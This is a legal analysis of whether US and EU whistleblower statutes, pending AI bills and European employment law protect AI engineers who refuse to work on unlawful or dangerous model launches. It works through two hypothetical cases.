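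Some AI work puts staff in physical danger. An engineer could refuse to stand next to a powerful robot running untested software, or a laboratory technician could refuse to follow a model's instructions for handling a pathogen without proper protective equipment. In California, they would also need to show that the work would violate a safety requirement, though a violation of the employer's general duty to provide a safe workplace might be enough.

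### Why refusing together is safer

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, with or without a union, when they take "concerted" action about their working conditions. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that the Act protected seven machinists who walked out of a bitterly cold workshop, whether or not walking out was sensible.

A lone refusal usually isn't "concerted" activity under the National Labor Relations Act. In the 1980s the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled against Kenneth Prill, who had refused to drive a truck with faulty brakes, because he had acted only for himself. An individual has a better claim when invoking a right in a union contract or acting on behalf of colleagues.

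Several engineers who refuse a launch together would therefore start in a stronger position than one who refuses alone, but they would have to connect the refusal to their own working conditions. In 2004 the board refused to protect nursing-home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because the employees' concern was for the residents. Engineers worried about the public could be denied protection for the same reason in both Case A and Case B. Refusing only the launch while doing the rest of their paid work would also be risky, since the act generally does not protect partial strikes.

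The act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement in powers such as hiring, disciplining or directing other employees. It may therefore not protect a safety lead who manages a team, even though that person is more likely than their staff to have authority to approve a launch.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and AI companies with public shareholders

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies who report fraud. OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Protection Provision* (2018) lists providing information, assisting an investigation and taking part in a proceeding as protected acts, but not refusal. The information must concern conduct that the employee reasonably believes is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a violation of Securities and Exchange Commission rules or federal law on shareholder fraud.

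In *Getman v. Southwest Securities* (2005), the Labor Department's appeals board ruled against a stock analyst who had resisted pressure to raise a rating, because she had not told the people pressing her that she thought the change would be illegal. No federal appeals court appears to have held since then that the act protects a refusal on its own. If an engineer refuses a task and tells a supervisor that it would deceive investors, the act can protect that explanation because it gives information to a supervisor. As under SB 53, the company can still win by proving that it would have dismissed anyone who left the task undone.

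The act already covers Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, as well as subsidiaries whose finances appear in their consolidated accounts. For a private AI developer, coverage generally begins when its public offering takes effect and it must file regular reports, not when it applies to list its shares. From then on, its statements to investors about safety can support a claim.

Suppose the company in Case A has told investors that it follows its safety framework. An engineer who knows that the promised tests are only half done can warn a manager that the launch would make this statement misleading. The act would protect that warning if the engineer reasonably believed that the company was committing fraud or breaking the commission's rules, but it would not protect a refusal to launch. In Case B the company has kept its promises, so there is nothing to report under the act unless the company has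 misled someone, perhaps by telling investors that it knows of no serious misuse after the engineer has found some.

Wire fraud does not have to involve shareholders, so an engineer at a public AI company could report under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that the company had deliberately lied to customers about a model's test results to sell them the model. The act also generally stops employers from using an agreement signed in advance to force retaliation claims into arbitration. If an AI company listed its shares, more of its disputes with whistleblowers could therefore reach open court.

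In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended the act to employees of private contractors that work for public companies, as Gitau and colleagues point out. OSHA's guidance limits this protection to reports about conduct by the public company or on its behalf. An outside tester hired by Meta could use the act to report that Meta was deceiving investors about a model. But having Meta as a customer would not be enough to let a private developer's engineer use the act to report the developer's own fraud.

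## Would the AI bills before Congress protect refusal?

None of the AI whistleblower proposals before Congress clearly protects an engineer who refuses work. The leading bill would protect employees who give information or help with investigations, and an amendment to the annual defence bill would do much the same. A House discussion draft has a cross-reference that might protect employees who refuse an unlawful order, but its wording is clumsy and at least one expert reads it more narrowly. None of these proposals appears to have become law as of early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

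### The protected acts in S. 1792

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. Its number is S. 1792, and the House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460. Section 3(a) forbids employers to retaliate against someone for a lawful act that falls under one of three clauses:

- clause (1) covers giving information about an AI violation or a security weakness to a regulator, a law-enforcement agency, the Attorney General or Congress
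- clause (2) covers starting, testifying in or assisting an official investigation or case that relates to such information
- clause (3) covers giving the information to a supervisor, or to a colleague who the employee reasonably believes can investigate the misconduct, stop it or otherwise deal with it.

None of these clauses mentions declining a task. An engineer fired for refusing to start a training run would have to argue, as under SB 53, that explaining the refusal gave a manager information. Clause (3) could well protect the explanation. But the bill's burden of proof, taken from an aviation whistleblower statute, is much the same as SB 53's, so a company that fires everyone who disobeys such an order could still win.

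Clause (2) might cover one narrow kind of refusal. Suppose a congressional committee investigating a company has asked for its test records, and a manager tells an engineer to delete them. An engineer who keeps the records is arguably assisting the investigation.

Clause (3) protects an engineer who warns a colleague with the authority to "terminate the misconduct", but not the colleague who acts on the warning and blocks the launch. That colleague would be protected only for passing the information on to someone else.

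The bill would still cover many more people than SB 53 does. It applies to any current or former employee or independent contractor, whatever their job, even if the employer isn't a frontier developer. For example, it would clearly cover an engineer who runs a computing cluster, while SB 53 might not.

### Why a warning is easier in Case B than in Case A

The bill defines an AI violation as either (A) any violation of federal law related to developing, deploying or using AI, or (B) "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

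Part (B) can apply even when no law is broken and, unlike SB 53, sets no minimum number of deaths. This is largely why Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the bill the gold standard for federal AI whistleblower legislation. He argues that legal work on frontier models could create serious risks that the government should know about.

In Case A, the launch breaches the company's safety framework, but the duty to follow that framework comes from California law, so the breach does not fall under part (A) of the definition. Gitau and colleagues criticise this gap and recommend adding state laws on AI. As the bill stands, the engineer would need to find a federal violation. The launch might violate the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids deceptive business practices, if the company has told customers that it follows its framework. Otherwise the engineer has to use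 part (B), and half-finished tests are weak evidence of a specific danger because nobody knows what the missing tests would find.

The engineer in Case B may already have found a form of misuse and can describe it. S. 1792 would therefore protect a warning more readily in Case B than in Case A, whereas most state whistleblower laws do the reverse.

Even in Case B, the words "failure to appropriately respond" could make the employee's claim harder to prove. Gitau and colleagues point out that no other federal whistleblower law contains them. The employee might have to show both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence. In Case B, the company has run every test it promised and would presumably cite those tests as its response.

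The wording also creates a timing problem. When an engineer tells a manager about a newly discovered danger, the company may not have had a chance to respond yet. Read strictly, the bill would protect only a later complaint that the company had ignored the danger. A court would probably try to avoid that result, since it would leave the first and most useful warning unprotected. Gitau and colleagues propose deleting the wording.

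### Remedies and the ban on waivers

An employee would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The U.S. Senate bill allows up to six years for the lawsuit, but it adopts the aviation statute's 90-day deadline for the initial complaint. An employee who relied on the six-year limit could miss that deadline and lose the claim.

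An employee who wins would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. Double back pay may be worth less to AI engineers than it sounds, because they often receive much of their pay as equity. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested equity as unsettled and want the bill to cover such equity expressly. They also want the bill to protect employees' immigration status, since someone on a work visa who loses their job may also lose the right to stay in the country.

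No contract or company policy could waive the rights in the bill, and an employer could not insist on arbitration first. But these protections cover only the rights that the bill itself creates. An engineer in California might bring a federal claim over a warning and a state claim under section 1102.5 over the refusal that followed. The company could then ask the court to send the refusal claim to arbitration, and the public might hear only about the warning.

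### The amendment to the defence bill

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, tried a faster route by submitting amendment 6115 to S. 4784, the Senate's defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. Congress treats such bills as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment's protections as nearly identical to those in S. 1792, so it presumably leaves out refusal too. They praise it for covering contractors as well as employees, although S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

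Submitting an amendment is an early and easy step. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists more than 200 amendments submitted that day, nearly all of them to the defence bill. The Senate ordered amendment 6115 "to lie on the table", which makes it available for a vote without scheduling one. On 20 August, Sayidali and colleagues still described a vote as possible.

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has a separate proposal on clinicians who override AI when treating patients. It would not help an engineer who refuses to build or release a model.

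### A possible right to refuse in the Great American AI Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a much larger proposal by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The 2 June text is a discussion draft, which invites comments before anyone introduces a bill. In July, Bullock wrote that neither sponsor seemed to have their party leaders' support.

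Section 113 of the draft copies much of S. 1792, including the remedies and the ban on waivers, but defines an AI violation as a violation of federal law only. It drops part (B), which covers dangers, and the protection for reporting security weaknesses. Bullock concludes that section 113 protects only employees who report federal violations and adds little in California, where state law already protects those reports.

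That conclusion does not account for another phrase in section 113. Besides information about an AI violation, the section covers "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the statute that protects federal employees. Those paragraphs protect disclosing a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and refusing an order that would require violating a law, rule or regulation. If the cross-reference gives private-sector AI employees the same rights, section 113 protects warnings in Case B and some refusals in Case A.

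The clause on dealing with managers supports this reading. It protects giving a supervisor information and also "carrying out such conduct with respect to" the supervisor. The quoted phrase fits refusing a supervisor's order but hardly fits making a disclosure.

An employer would have a serious reply, because the two paragraphs protect only federal employees and applicants for federal jobs, so they never protected a private engineer's refusal. The employer could add that when Congress wants to protect refusal, it usually says so plainly, as it did for makers of consumer products. But the employer's reading would leave the cross-reference with almost no effect, and courts try to avoid reading a statute that way. The engineer's argument is respectable, but relying on it to refuse an order would be unwise.

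Even if the argument succeeded, the engineer would probably have to be right about the law, because the refusal clause for federal employees does not mention belief. A few words added to the next draft could settle both questions. Bullock reports that Trahan's office has signalled it may be willing to strengthen the whistleblower section.

### The July 2026 proposal to protect refusal

On 15 July 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), an advocacy group, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA) published amendments to S. 1792, written by Gitau and colleagues. One amendment would protect "refusing to obey any directive" that a person reasonably believes would require them to violate a federal law, rule or regulation, or a state one related to AI. It is modelled on the federal-employee statute, with the reasonable-belief standard added.

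If the engineer in Case A refused the launch after misreading the framework, section 1102.5(c) would not protect the refusal. The amendment would protect it as long as the reading was reasonable. As under section 1102.5(c), the company could not use a protected refusal as its independent reason for the dismissal.

The amendment would help most in states with weak laws of their own. An engineer working from home in Texas for a San Francisco company could cite SB 53 in refusing to take part in a launch, without first persuading a court to apply California employment law.

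However, the wording covers a directive that would require "the covered individual" to violate the law, and the duty to follow a safety framework falls on the developer. An employer could argue that an order to launch a model does not require the engineer personally to violate anything. The engineer would answer that a company can act only through its employees, and many judges would find that persuasive. California avoids the problem by protecting a refusal to participate in an activity that "would result in" a violation, and AIWI and CARMA could borrow those words.

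An engineer who does not follow a manager's order to sign is refusing a directive, so the amendment could apply. An engineer who ends a training run that others want to continue is refusing a directive only if someone has ordered them to keep it going.

The amendment would not protect the engineer in Case B, because the launch is lawful and an engineer who knows that cannot reasonably believe that the order requires a violation. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to protect people who report lawful dangers, but they do not propose protecting people who refuse to create them.

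### Should Congress protect refusing lawful but dangerous work?

Congress could protect the engineer in Case B by letting employees refuse work that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues report three decades of case law on that phrase, and Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. S. 1792 would already require judges and juries to apply the phrase to AI, and a refusal clause would raise the same question about the same evidence.

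Without such a clause, the bill would produce a result that is hard to defend. It would protect an engineer who warns a manager that a launch might kill thousands of people, but the company could fire the same engineer for refusing an order to carry out the launch.

There are also good arguments against protecting refusal. Juries would have to settle disputes between engineers about how dangerous a model was, as they may already have to in New York. A weak performer who expected to be fired could refuse a task on safety grounds to gain some legal protection. And S. 1792 has sponsors from both parties, perhaps partly because it requires so little of employers. A bill that let staff turn down lawful work might lose some of those sponsors, and if it then failed, employees would have no federal protection even for warnings.

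Others may object that whistleblowers cannot substitute for regulation. If a launch is so dangerous that an engineer should be free to refuse it, the law should arguably forbid the launch. A right to refuse works only if someone at the company notices the danger, understands it and can risk a long lawsuit, and even then a colleague may do the work instead. Bullock argues that the federal government should start building up its regulators now, because only it has the resources to oversee advanced AI and it cannot acquire the necessary expertise in a few months.

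This is a strong argument for regulation but a fairly weak one against protecting refusal. If regulators need years to become effective, employees will face lawful but dangerous orders in the meantime. Regulation may also leave gaps. Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, independent auditors would judge whether a large developer's safeguards were adequate, but Bullock warns that the developer might not have to act meaningfully on their recommendations. If an auditor found the safeguards against biological misuse inadequate and the company launched anyway, the launch might still be lawful. An engineer who refused to help would then be in Case B, with unusually good evidence.

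A narrower rule could answer some of the objections. Congress could limit protection to refusals made after the engineer has described the danger to a manager and the company has failed to deal with it, much as truck drivers must first ask for a repair. "Failure to appropriately respond" would be a sensible condition for protecting refusals, though it makes little sense as a condition for protecting reports. The company could show its evidence, and the engineer would know better when protection began. Congress would still need to define an appropriate response, because otherwise an employer could defeat most claims by holding a short meeting about the danger.

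### What a three-year preemption would change

Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives draft would preempt, or override, some state AI laws. States could not keep or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The section would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) lists the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those it would cover. Bullock finds no consensus on which other laws it would cover, because no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating."

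State laws of general applicability would survive, and so would common-law remedies such as the public-policy claim. California's section 1102.5 should be safe because it applies in every industry. New York's section 740 is also a general law, so an engineer there could still refuse a dangerous but lawful launch. SB 53's whistleblower section is more vulnerable because it applies only to frontier developers. An employee could argue that it regulates retaliation, not model development, but the outcome is uncertain.

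What follows is an inference from the draft's wording, which Congress may change and no court has interpreted.

An engineer in California who refuses a launch in Case A relies on section 1102.5(c) together with SB 53's duty to follow a safety framework. The draft would leave section 1102.5(c) alone but probably suspend the SB 53 duty. The definition of development that Bullock quotes includes evaluating a model before deployment and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds, and the broken promise in Case A concerns that kind of evaluation. The engineer could respond that a launch is a deployment and that the draft spares state rules on activities "occurring upon or after" deployment, but the company has the better argument.

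The draft would also create a replacement in Section 111(a), which would require a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, in nearly the same words as SB 53. California's Section 1102.5(c) protects refusals to violate federal as well as state statutes, so an engineer could refuse to work on a launch that breached the framework because the launch would violate the new federal law.

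However, the state duty might end before the federal duty begins. Preemption would apparently start on enactment, but developers would have up to a year after that to comply with section 111(a). The table assumes that Congress enacts the draft unchanged on 1 July 2027.

| Period | SB 53 duty to follow a framework | Federal duty to follow a framework | Framework law that an engineer in Case A could cite |
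|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 to June 2028 | Probably suspended | Not yet due | Possibly none |
| July 2028 to June 2030 | Probably suspended | In force | Section 111(a) |
| From July 2030, unless Congress renews the law | Probably enforceable again | Expired | SB 53 |

During the first year, an engineer in Case A might have the right to refuse illegal work while no framework law makes the work illegal. Congress could prevent this by delaying preemption until the federal duty begins.

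From the second year, the engineer might be better off than under SB 53, which lets companies publish vague frameworks. Bullock describes xAI's framework, for example, as cursory and general but still enough to comply with California law. The draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for frameworks and write rules on how companies assess catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5(c) also covers federal regulations, so a clear rule from the department could support a refusal even if the company's framework was vague. Bullock is not confident that the department would make this a priority.

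The auditors would check twice a year whether each large developer was following its framework. A finding that it was not would also help an engineer who refused work prove an actual violation, as California courts require. The reports would go to the government and be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the engineer would probably see them only by suing the company and demanding them.

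Some of SB 53's weaknesses would remain. The federal duty to follow a framework would have the same revenue threshold, and companies would still have 30 days to publish a material change to their framework.

The federal duty would give an engineer in Texas much less protection, because courts there protect only refusals to commit acts that carry criminal penalties. Breaching section 111(a) would carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day, so an engineer there who refused to help with a breach would be protected only if the cross-reference in section 113 worked as a right to refuse, or if Congress adopted the wording that AIWI and CARMA proposed.

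## Does the EU Whistleblower Directive protect refusal?

Unlike Congress, the European Union has already passed a whistleblower law that covers AI, but it too protects reporting and not refusal. If an engineer in Dublin reports an unlawful launch and is later punished, a court must presume that the punishment was retaliation. Whether the engineer is protected for refusing to work on the launch depends on national law.

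### Who can report, and about what

An EU directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws, so an employee normally relies on the national law in court. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, required member states to pass those laws by 17 December 2021. The United Kingdom had left the EU by then, so it did not have to pass one.

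The Directive covers breaches of EU law in ten areas:

- public procurement
- financial services and money laundering
- product safety
- transport safety
- the environment
- radiation and nuclear safety
- food safety and animal welfare
- public health
- consumer protection
- privacy, personal data and network security.

The directive also covers breaches that affect the EU's finances or the rules of its internal market, such as competition law. An act that isn't plainly illegal can still count as a breach if it would "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules. Breaches that haven't happened yet are covered if they are very likely to happen, so an engineer can report a launch before it takes place.

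The Directive protects many more people than California's SB 53. Besides employees, it covers self-employed workers, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, former staff, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. A freelance red-teamer would qualify, and so would an employee of an outside firm that tests models for a developer.

Article 6 sets two conditions. The person must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that it fell within the Directive's scope, which protects someone who makes a reasonable mistake about either. The person must also have used one of three routes:

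- an internal report through the employer's reporting channel, which companies with 50 or more workers must have
- an external report to a public authority, which the person may make without reporting internally first
- a public disclosure, for example to a journalist, if the case meets the conditions in Article 15.

Under Article 15, a person may go public after reporting to an authority, with or without an internal report first, if nobody has taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months. They may go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the breach could put the public in imminent or obvious danger, for example in an emergency or where the harm could not be undone. They may also do so if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little chance of working. An engineer who learns on Monday of an unlawful and dangerous launch planned for Friday could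 therefore speak to the press, a disclosure that SB 53 does not protect.

### Why refusal falls outside the Directive

Article 19 lists fifteen kinds of retaliation that member states must prohibit, including dismissal, demotion, transfer of duties and disciplinary measures. The list covers almost anything a company might do to an engineer who refuses a task. But the Directive defines retaliation as an act or omission "prompted by internal or external reporting or by public disclosure", so dismissing someone because they refused a task does not meet the definition.

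Article 21 has the same limit. It protects people from liability for reporting, and for obtaining the information they report unless they committed a separate crime to get it. National law still governs any other liability for "acts or omissions" that are unrelated to the report or "not necessary for revealing a breach". A refusal is an omission of this kind, since the engineer can reveal that the tests are unfinished without refusing to launch the model. This provision may apply only to lawsuits and prosecutions, not to dismissal, but that would not make dismissal for refusing count as retaliation under the Directive.

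### When the engineer explains the refusal

The Directive allows a "report" to be oral and prescribes no particular wording. If an engineer tells a manager, "I won't launch this because we haven't finished the tests the law requires," the engineer communicates information about a breach by giving that reason. But Article 6 protects internal reports made "in accordance with Article 7", which deals with the company's formal reporting channel, so a conversation with a manager may not count.

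The US whistleblower advocacy group Government Accountability Project argues in *Raising the Floor*, its 2026 study of all 27 national laws, that telling a supervisor should count as internal reporting. The group points out that the Directive's definition mentions no particular channel, and that most disclosures happen in ordinary conversations with supervisors. Most national legislatures have taken a narrower view. The study found that 21 of the 27 countries did not adequately protect disclosures that employees make as part of their job, usually because the law protects them only if they use the prescribed channel. Countries did worse on this measure than on any other in the study. This matters a good deal for safety staff, whose job is to tell managers about problems.

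An engineer who intends to refuse should therefore file a formal report first, because a dismissal that comes before the report cannot have been prompted by it. In about half a dozen countries, according to the study, protection begins only when the person submits the report. In Czechia, this rule came from the courts, not the statute.

Suppose the engineer reports the unfinished tests through the company's channel on Monday, refuses to work on the launch on Wednesday, and loses their job on Thursday. Under Article 21(5), the engineer has to prove only that they made a report and suffered a detriment. The court must then presume that the dismissal was retaliation for the report unless the company proves that it had "duly justified grounds". In the United States, by contrast, Devin Kim's lawyers have to rely largely on dates to link his warnings to his dismissal.

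The company would argue that it dismissed the engineer for Wednesday's refusal. Whether that defence succeeds depends on how strictly the national court reads the test. The Directive's preamble requires an employer to show that its action was "not linked in any way" to the report. That is hard to show when the report and the refusal concerned the same launch and came two days apart. But the preamble does not bind courts as the articles do, and many national laws are looser. The Government Accountability Project gave 14 countries, including Germany and Ireland, no credit for their burden-of-proof rules. It warns that broad wording about "justified reasons" encourages employers to investigate a whistleblower until they find a reason for dismissal. Here the employer would not need to investigate, because the engineer openly refused an order.

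The engineer has a stronger case if the order was unlawful. An employer has to show that its grounds were justified as well as genuine, and it is hard to see how refusing to help break EU law could justify a dismissal. This resembles the argument about "legitimate" reasons under SB 53. If the order was lawful, the court would have to decide under national employment law whether the engineer's contract required them to obey it.

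The Directive also requires countries to offer interim relief while a case continues, but the Government Accountability Project found no meaningful interim relief in ten of them. Bulgaria has an unusually strong rule. A public authority there can certify that someone is a whistleblower, which suspends the alleged retaliation until an inspection or court case ends.

### How the AI Act brings AI under the Directive

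The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, is not one of the laws listed in the Directive. Article 87 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Directive to reports that someone has broken the Act and to the protection of the people who make those reports. Because it covers only reporting, Article 87 adds a subject that people can report on but does not protect any new kind of act.

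The protection has applied since 2 August 2026. An EU notice quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* gave that date in advance. The Digital Omnibus, a late amendment, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed some of the Act's other duties, according to *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. But it kept 2 August as the general starting date, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a guide by the security company Bright Defense. The postponements mainly concern high-risk AI systems and do not appear to include Article 87.

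Before August, someone who reported a breach of the AI Act had no automatic protection under the Directive. They could still qualify if the same conduct breached another law the Directive covered, as AIWI pointed out in its guide for insiders. For example, a model that leaks personal data may also breach privacy law.

Some countries list the EU laws that their whistleblower statute covers, and several have not added newer ones, according to a review of national laws on EU Monitor. An employer in such a country could argue that the statute does not cover reports about the AI Act. The engineer could reply that the AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly without any national statute. The engineer probably has the better argument, but no court appears to have ruled on it. The question should not arise in countries that protect reports about any breach of the law.

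The Directive also offers little to an engineer in San Francisco whose employer sells a model in Europe. The engineer can report a breach of the AI Act to the EU, but the right to sue over retaliation comes from the laws of member states, and a California court would have no obvious reason to apply them. If an engineer in Dublin discovered today that a company had misrepresented a model to avoid EU testing, as Kim's lawyers allege of xAI, Irish law should protect the engineer for reporting it, but the Directive would not protect the engineer for refusing to help with the misrepresentation.

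### The AI Office's channel and the Code of Practice

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, runs an external reporting channel. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone professionally connected to a provider of such a model can report a suspected violation in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions without giving their name. Because the Directive treats reports to EU bodies as external reports, someone who uses the channel can qualify for the Directive's protection.

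According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and decides within fourteen whether it can handle the case. Feedback on what it has done can take three months, or six in exceptional cases, so an engineer whose launch is days away is unlikely to hear anything useful in time.

The Commission's description of the tool does not mention declining or stopping work. Anonymity can weaken the position of an engineer who plans to refuse, because a company that does not know about the report can fairly easily prove that it dismissed the engineer for the refusal alone. To benefit from the presumption, the engineer may have to let the employer know about the report.

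Developers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. The safety and security chapter commits companies to promoting a healthy risk culture. One example it gives is not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe. Systemic risks are the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

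This is weaker than an enforceable right, because the Code offers it as an example of good practice and an employee cannot sue under the Code. It is broader than the Directive in one respect, because it covers information about risks even when no law has been breached. No example in the chapter's list covers an employee who refuses or stops a task. The closest is about letting staff challenge decisions on systemic risk, which fits an objection better than a refusal.

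### Do any member states add a right to refuse?

The Directive sets a minimum, and Article 25 lets countries give whistleblowers more protection. Many have done so, but no country's implementing law appears to include a general right to refuse work. The Government Accountability Project's selection of national rules that go beyond the Directive includes no such right. This is only modest evidence, because refusal was not among the 20 standards the group used to assess each country, and the group could easily have missed a clause in one statute.

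The closest example is Article L.271-1 of Luxembourg's Labour Code, which is separate from the law that implements the Directive. The article protects employees in corruption cases, as DataGuidance's *Luxembourg* explains, and it appears to cover both refusing to go along with suspected corruption and protesting about it. Once the employee establishes facts that suggest a reprisal, the employer must justify its conduct by other objective factors, according to Luxembourg's Office des signalements, which advises whistleblowers.

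In a case before Luxembourg's Tribunal du travail (2025), an employee dismissed in January 2025 asked the court to annul his dismissal under the whistleblower law or, failing that, under Article L.271-1. An AI engineer could try the same approach if a manager ordered them to bribe an official who was reviewing a model. It would not help an engineer ordered to launch a dangerous model, because that is not corruption.

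More countries have widened what people can report. France and the Netherlands protect some reports made in the public interest, and Ireland's list of reportable wrongdoing includes danger to anyone's health or safety. These laws could protect someone who warns about a dangerous but lawful launch, but they do not give that person a right to refuse. The Government Accountability Project criticises Spain, Denmark, Greece and other countries for limiting protection to reports about breaches of EU law or setting extra hurdles for reports about national law.

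### The Commission's unfinished evaluation

The Commission was due to publish a full evaluation of the Directive by 17 December 2025. It was still working on the evaluation in late November 2026, when national experts met in Brussels with a study's preliminary findings on their agenda, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, a notice from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije). The public questionnaire had closed on 22 April, Nowers and Terracol note in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (2026). No final report or proposal to amend the Directive appears to be public yet.

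Most of the pressure to change the Directive is for a wider scope. NEIWA (2026), a network of the national authorities that handle whistleblowing, wants it to cover serious wrongdoing in general, including breaches of national law. NEIWA also wants courts to apply the reversed burden of proof consistently and asks for guidance on interim measures, such as suspending a dismissal while a case continues. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and civil society, reports in its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* that many people it consulted find the scope too narrow, especially on workplace issues.

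NEIWA's recommendations do not include a right to refuse. A wider scope would still help some engineers who refuse, because more of them could make a protected report first and then rely on the presumption. But the Whistleblowing International Network's *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* warns that the EU's drive to cut red tape could weaken the existing protections if legislators reopen the Directive.

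### Case A and Case B under the Directive

In Case A, breaching the safety framework may violate SB 53, but the Directive does not cover breaches of Californian law. The engineer needs a breach of EU law, and if the company offers the model in Europe, its conduct probably breaches the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Providers of such models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks.

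Skipping half of the promised tests does not necessarily breach these duties, because the company might have done enough in other ways. But it gives the engineer reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, which is all the Directive requires. A report through the company's channel or to the AI Office should therefore qualify for protection. If the engineer then refuses to work on the launch, the Directive does not protect the refusal. An engineer dismissed for refusing would have to rely on the presumption and persuade the court that disobeying an unlawful order does not justify dismissal.

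Case B is more uncertain in Europe than in California because the AI Act's duties are open-ended. The company has run every test it promised, but the Act also requires it to mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among its examples. If an engineer has found that a model gives practical help with a pathogen, and managers plan to launch it unchanged, the engineer could reasonably believe that the company is breaching this duty. The facts of Case B would then support a protected report, even if a court later decided that the company had done enough.

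Other dangers may breach no EU law. The model might be too small for the rules on systemic risk, or the harm might be serious but limited to a few users. If no product-safety, consumer or other covered law applies either, and the engineer has no reasonable grounds to think one does, the Directive does not protect even the report. The engineer would need a broader national law, such as Ireland's, to report the danger safely. If they refused the work, they would have to rely on the general rules on dismissal.

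## Do European employment laws protect refusal where whistleblower law does not?

European employment laws protect some refusals. An engineer in Case B, who refuses to carry out a lawful launch that seems seriously dangerous, has a good argument in Berlin, an uncertain one in London and a weak one in Paris. These arguments come from general rules on dismissal, the orders a manager may give, and danger at work.

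### When an employee has to obey

Most European employers have to justify a dismissal, and disobedience justifies it only if the employee had a duty to obey.

Germany's dismissal statute generally applies after six months' service, in businesses with more than ten employees. The employer must base the dismissal on the employee's conduct, on a personal reason such as long-term illness, or on the needs of the business. In France the employer needs a "real and serious" cause. In Great Britain an employee with two years' service can challenge a dismissal as unfair. The employer must then show a permitted reason, and must have acted reasonably in relying on it. Under the Employment Rights Act 2025, the service requirement is due to fall to six months on 1 January 2027.

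Employees generally have no duty to obey an order to break the law. In *Morrish v Henlys* (1973), a British court held that a garage had unfairly dismissed a man who refused to accept false entries in its diesel records. The engineer in Case A is therefore in a fairly strong position if the launch would break a law that binds the company in the country where the engineer works, such as the AI Act in Germany or France.

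An order can also fall outside the employee's job. The law firm Ogletree describes a dispute between Germany's maritime agency and its radiation protection officer over gender-neutral wording in safety instructions. The firm concludes that employers can discipline employees only for disobeying directions within their area of responsibility. An engineer hired solely to evaluate models might therefore be free to refuse an order to launch one. British tribunals give employers more leeway. In *Farrant v Woodroffe School* (1998), a school fairly dismissed an employee for disobeying an order that his contract did not allow, because the school had reasonably relied on advice that the order was allowed.

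In Case B the order is lawful and, for most engineers, part of the job. An engineer who refuses it needs a rule that limits lawful orders on grounds of danger or conscience.

### The right to leave danger and the right to act against it

The EU's main rules on danger at work are in the *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (1989), also known as Directive 89/391, which applies to nearly all public and private employers. Article 8 contains two protections that lawyers sometimes treat as one, though they concern danger to different people.

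Article 8(4) protects workers who leave their workstation or a dangerous area because of "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger". Because it protects workers getting themselves to safety, it does not help an engineer in an office, who is in no particular danger at their desk.

Article 8(5) covers acting against danger to "other persons" as well as to the worker. The employer must ensure that workers can take appropriate steps to avoid the consequences of the danger, given their knowledge and the technical means they have. Workers must not suffer for doing so unless they were careless or negligent.

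Article 8(5) applies only if the worker cannot contact their immediate superior. It is unlikely to cover Case B, where the superior is the person giving the order. It might cover an engineer on a night shift who cannot reach anyone while a model attacks a hospital's computers.

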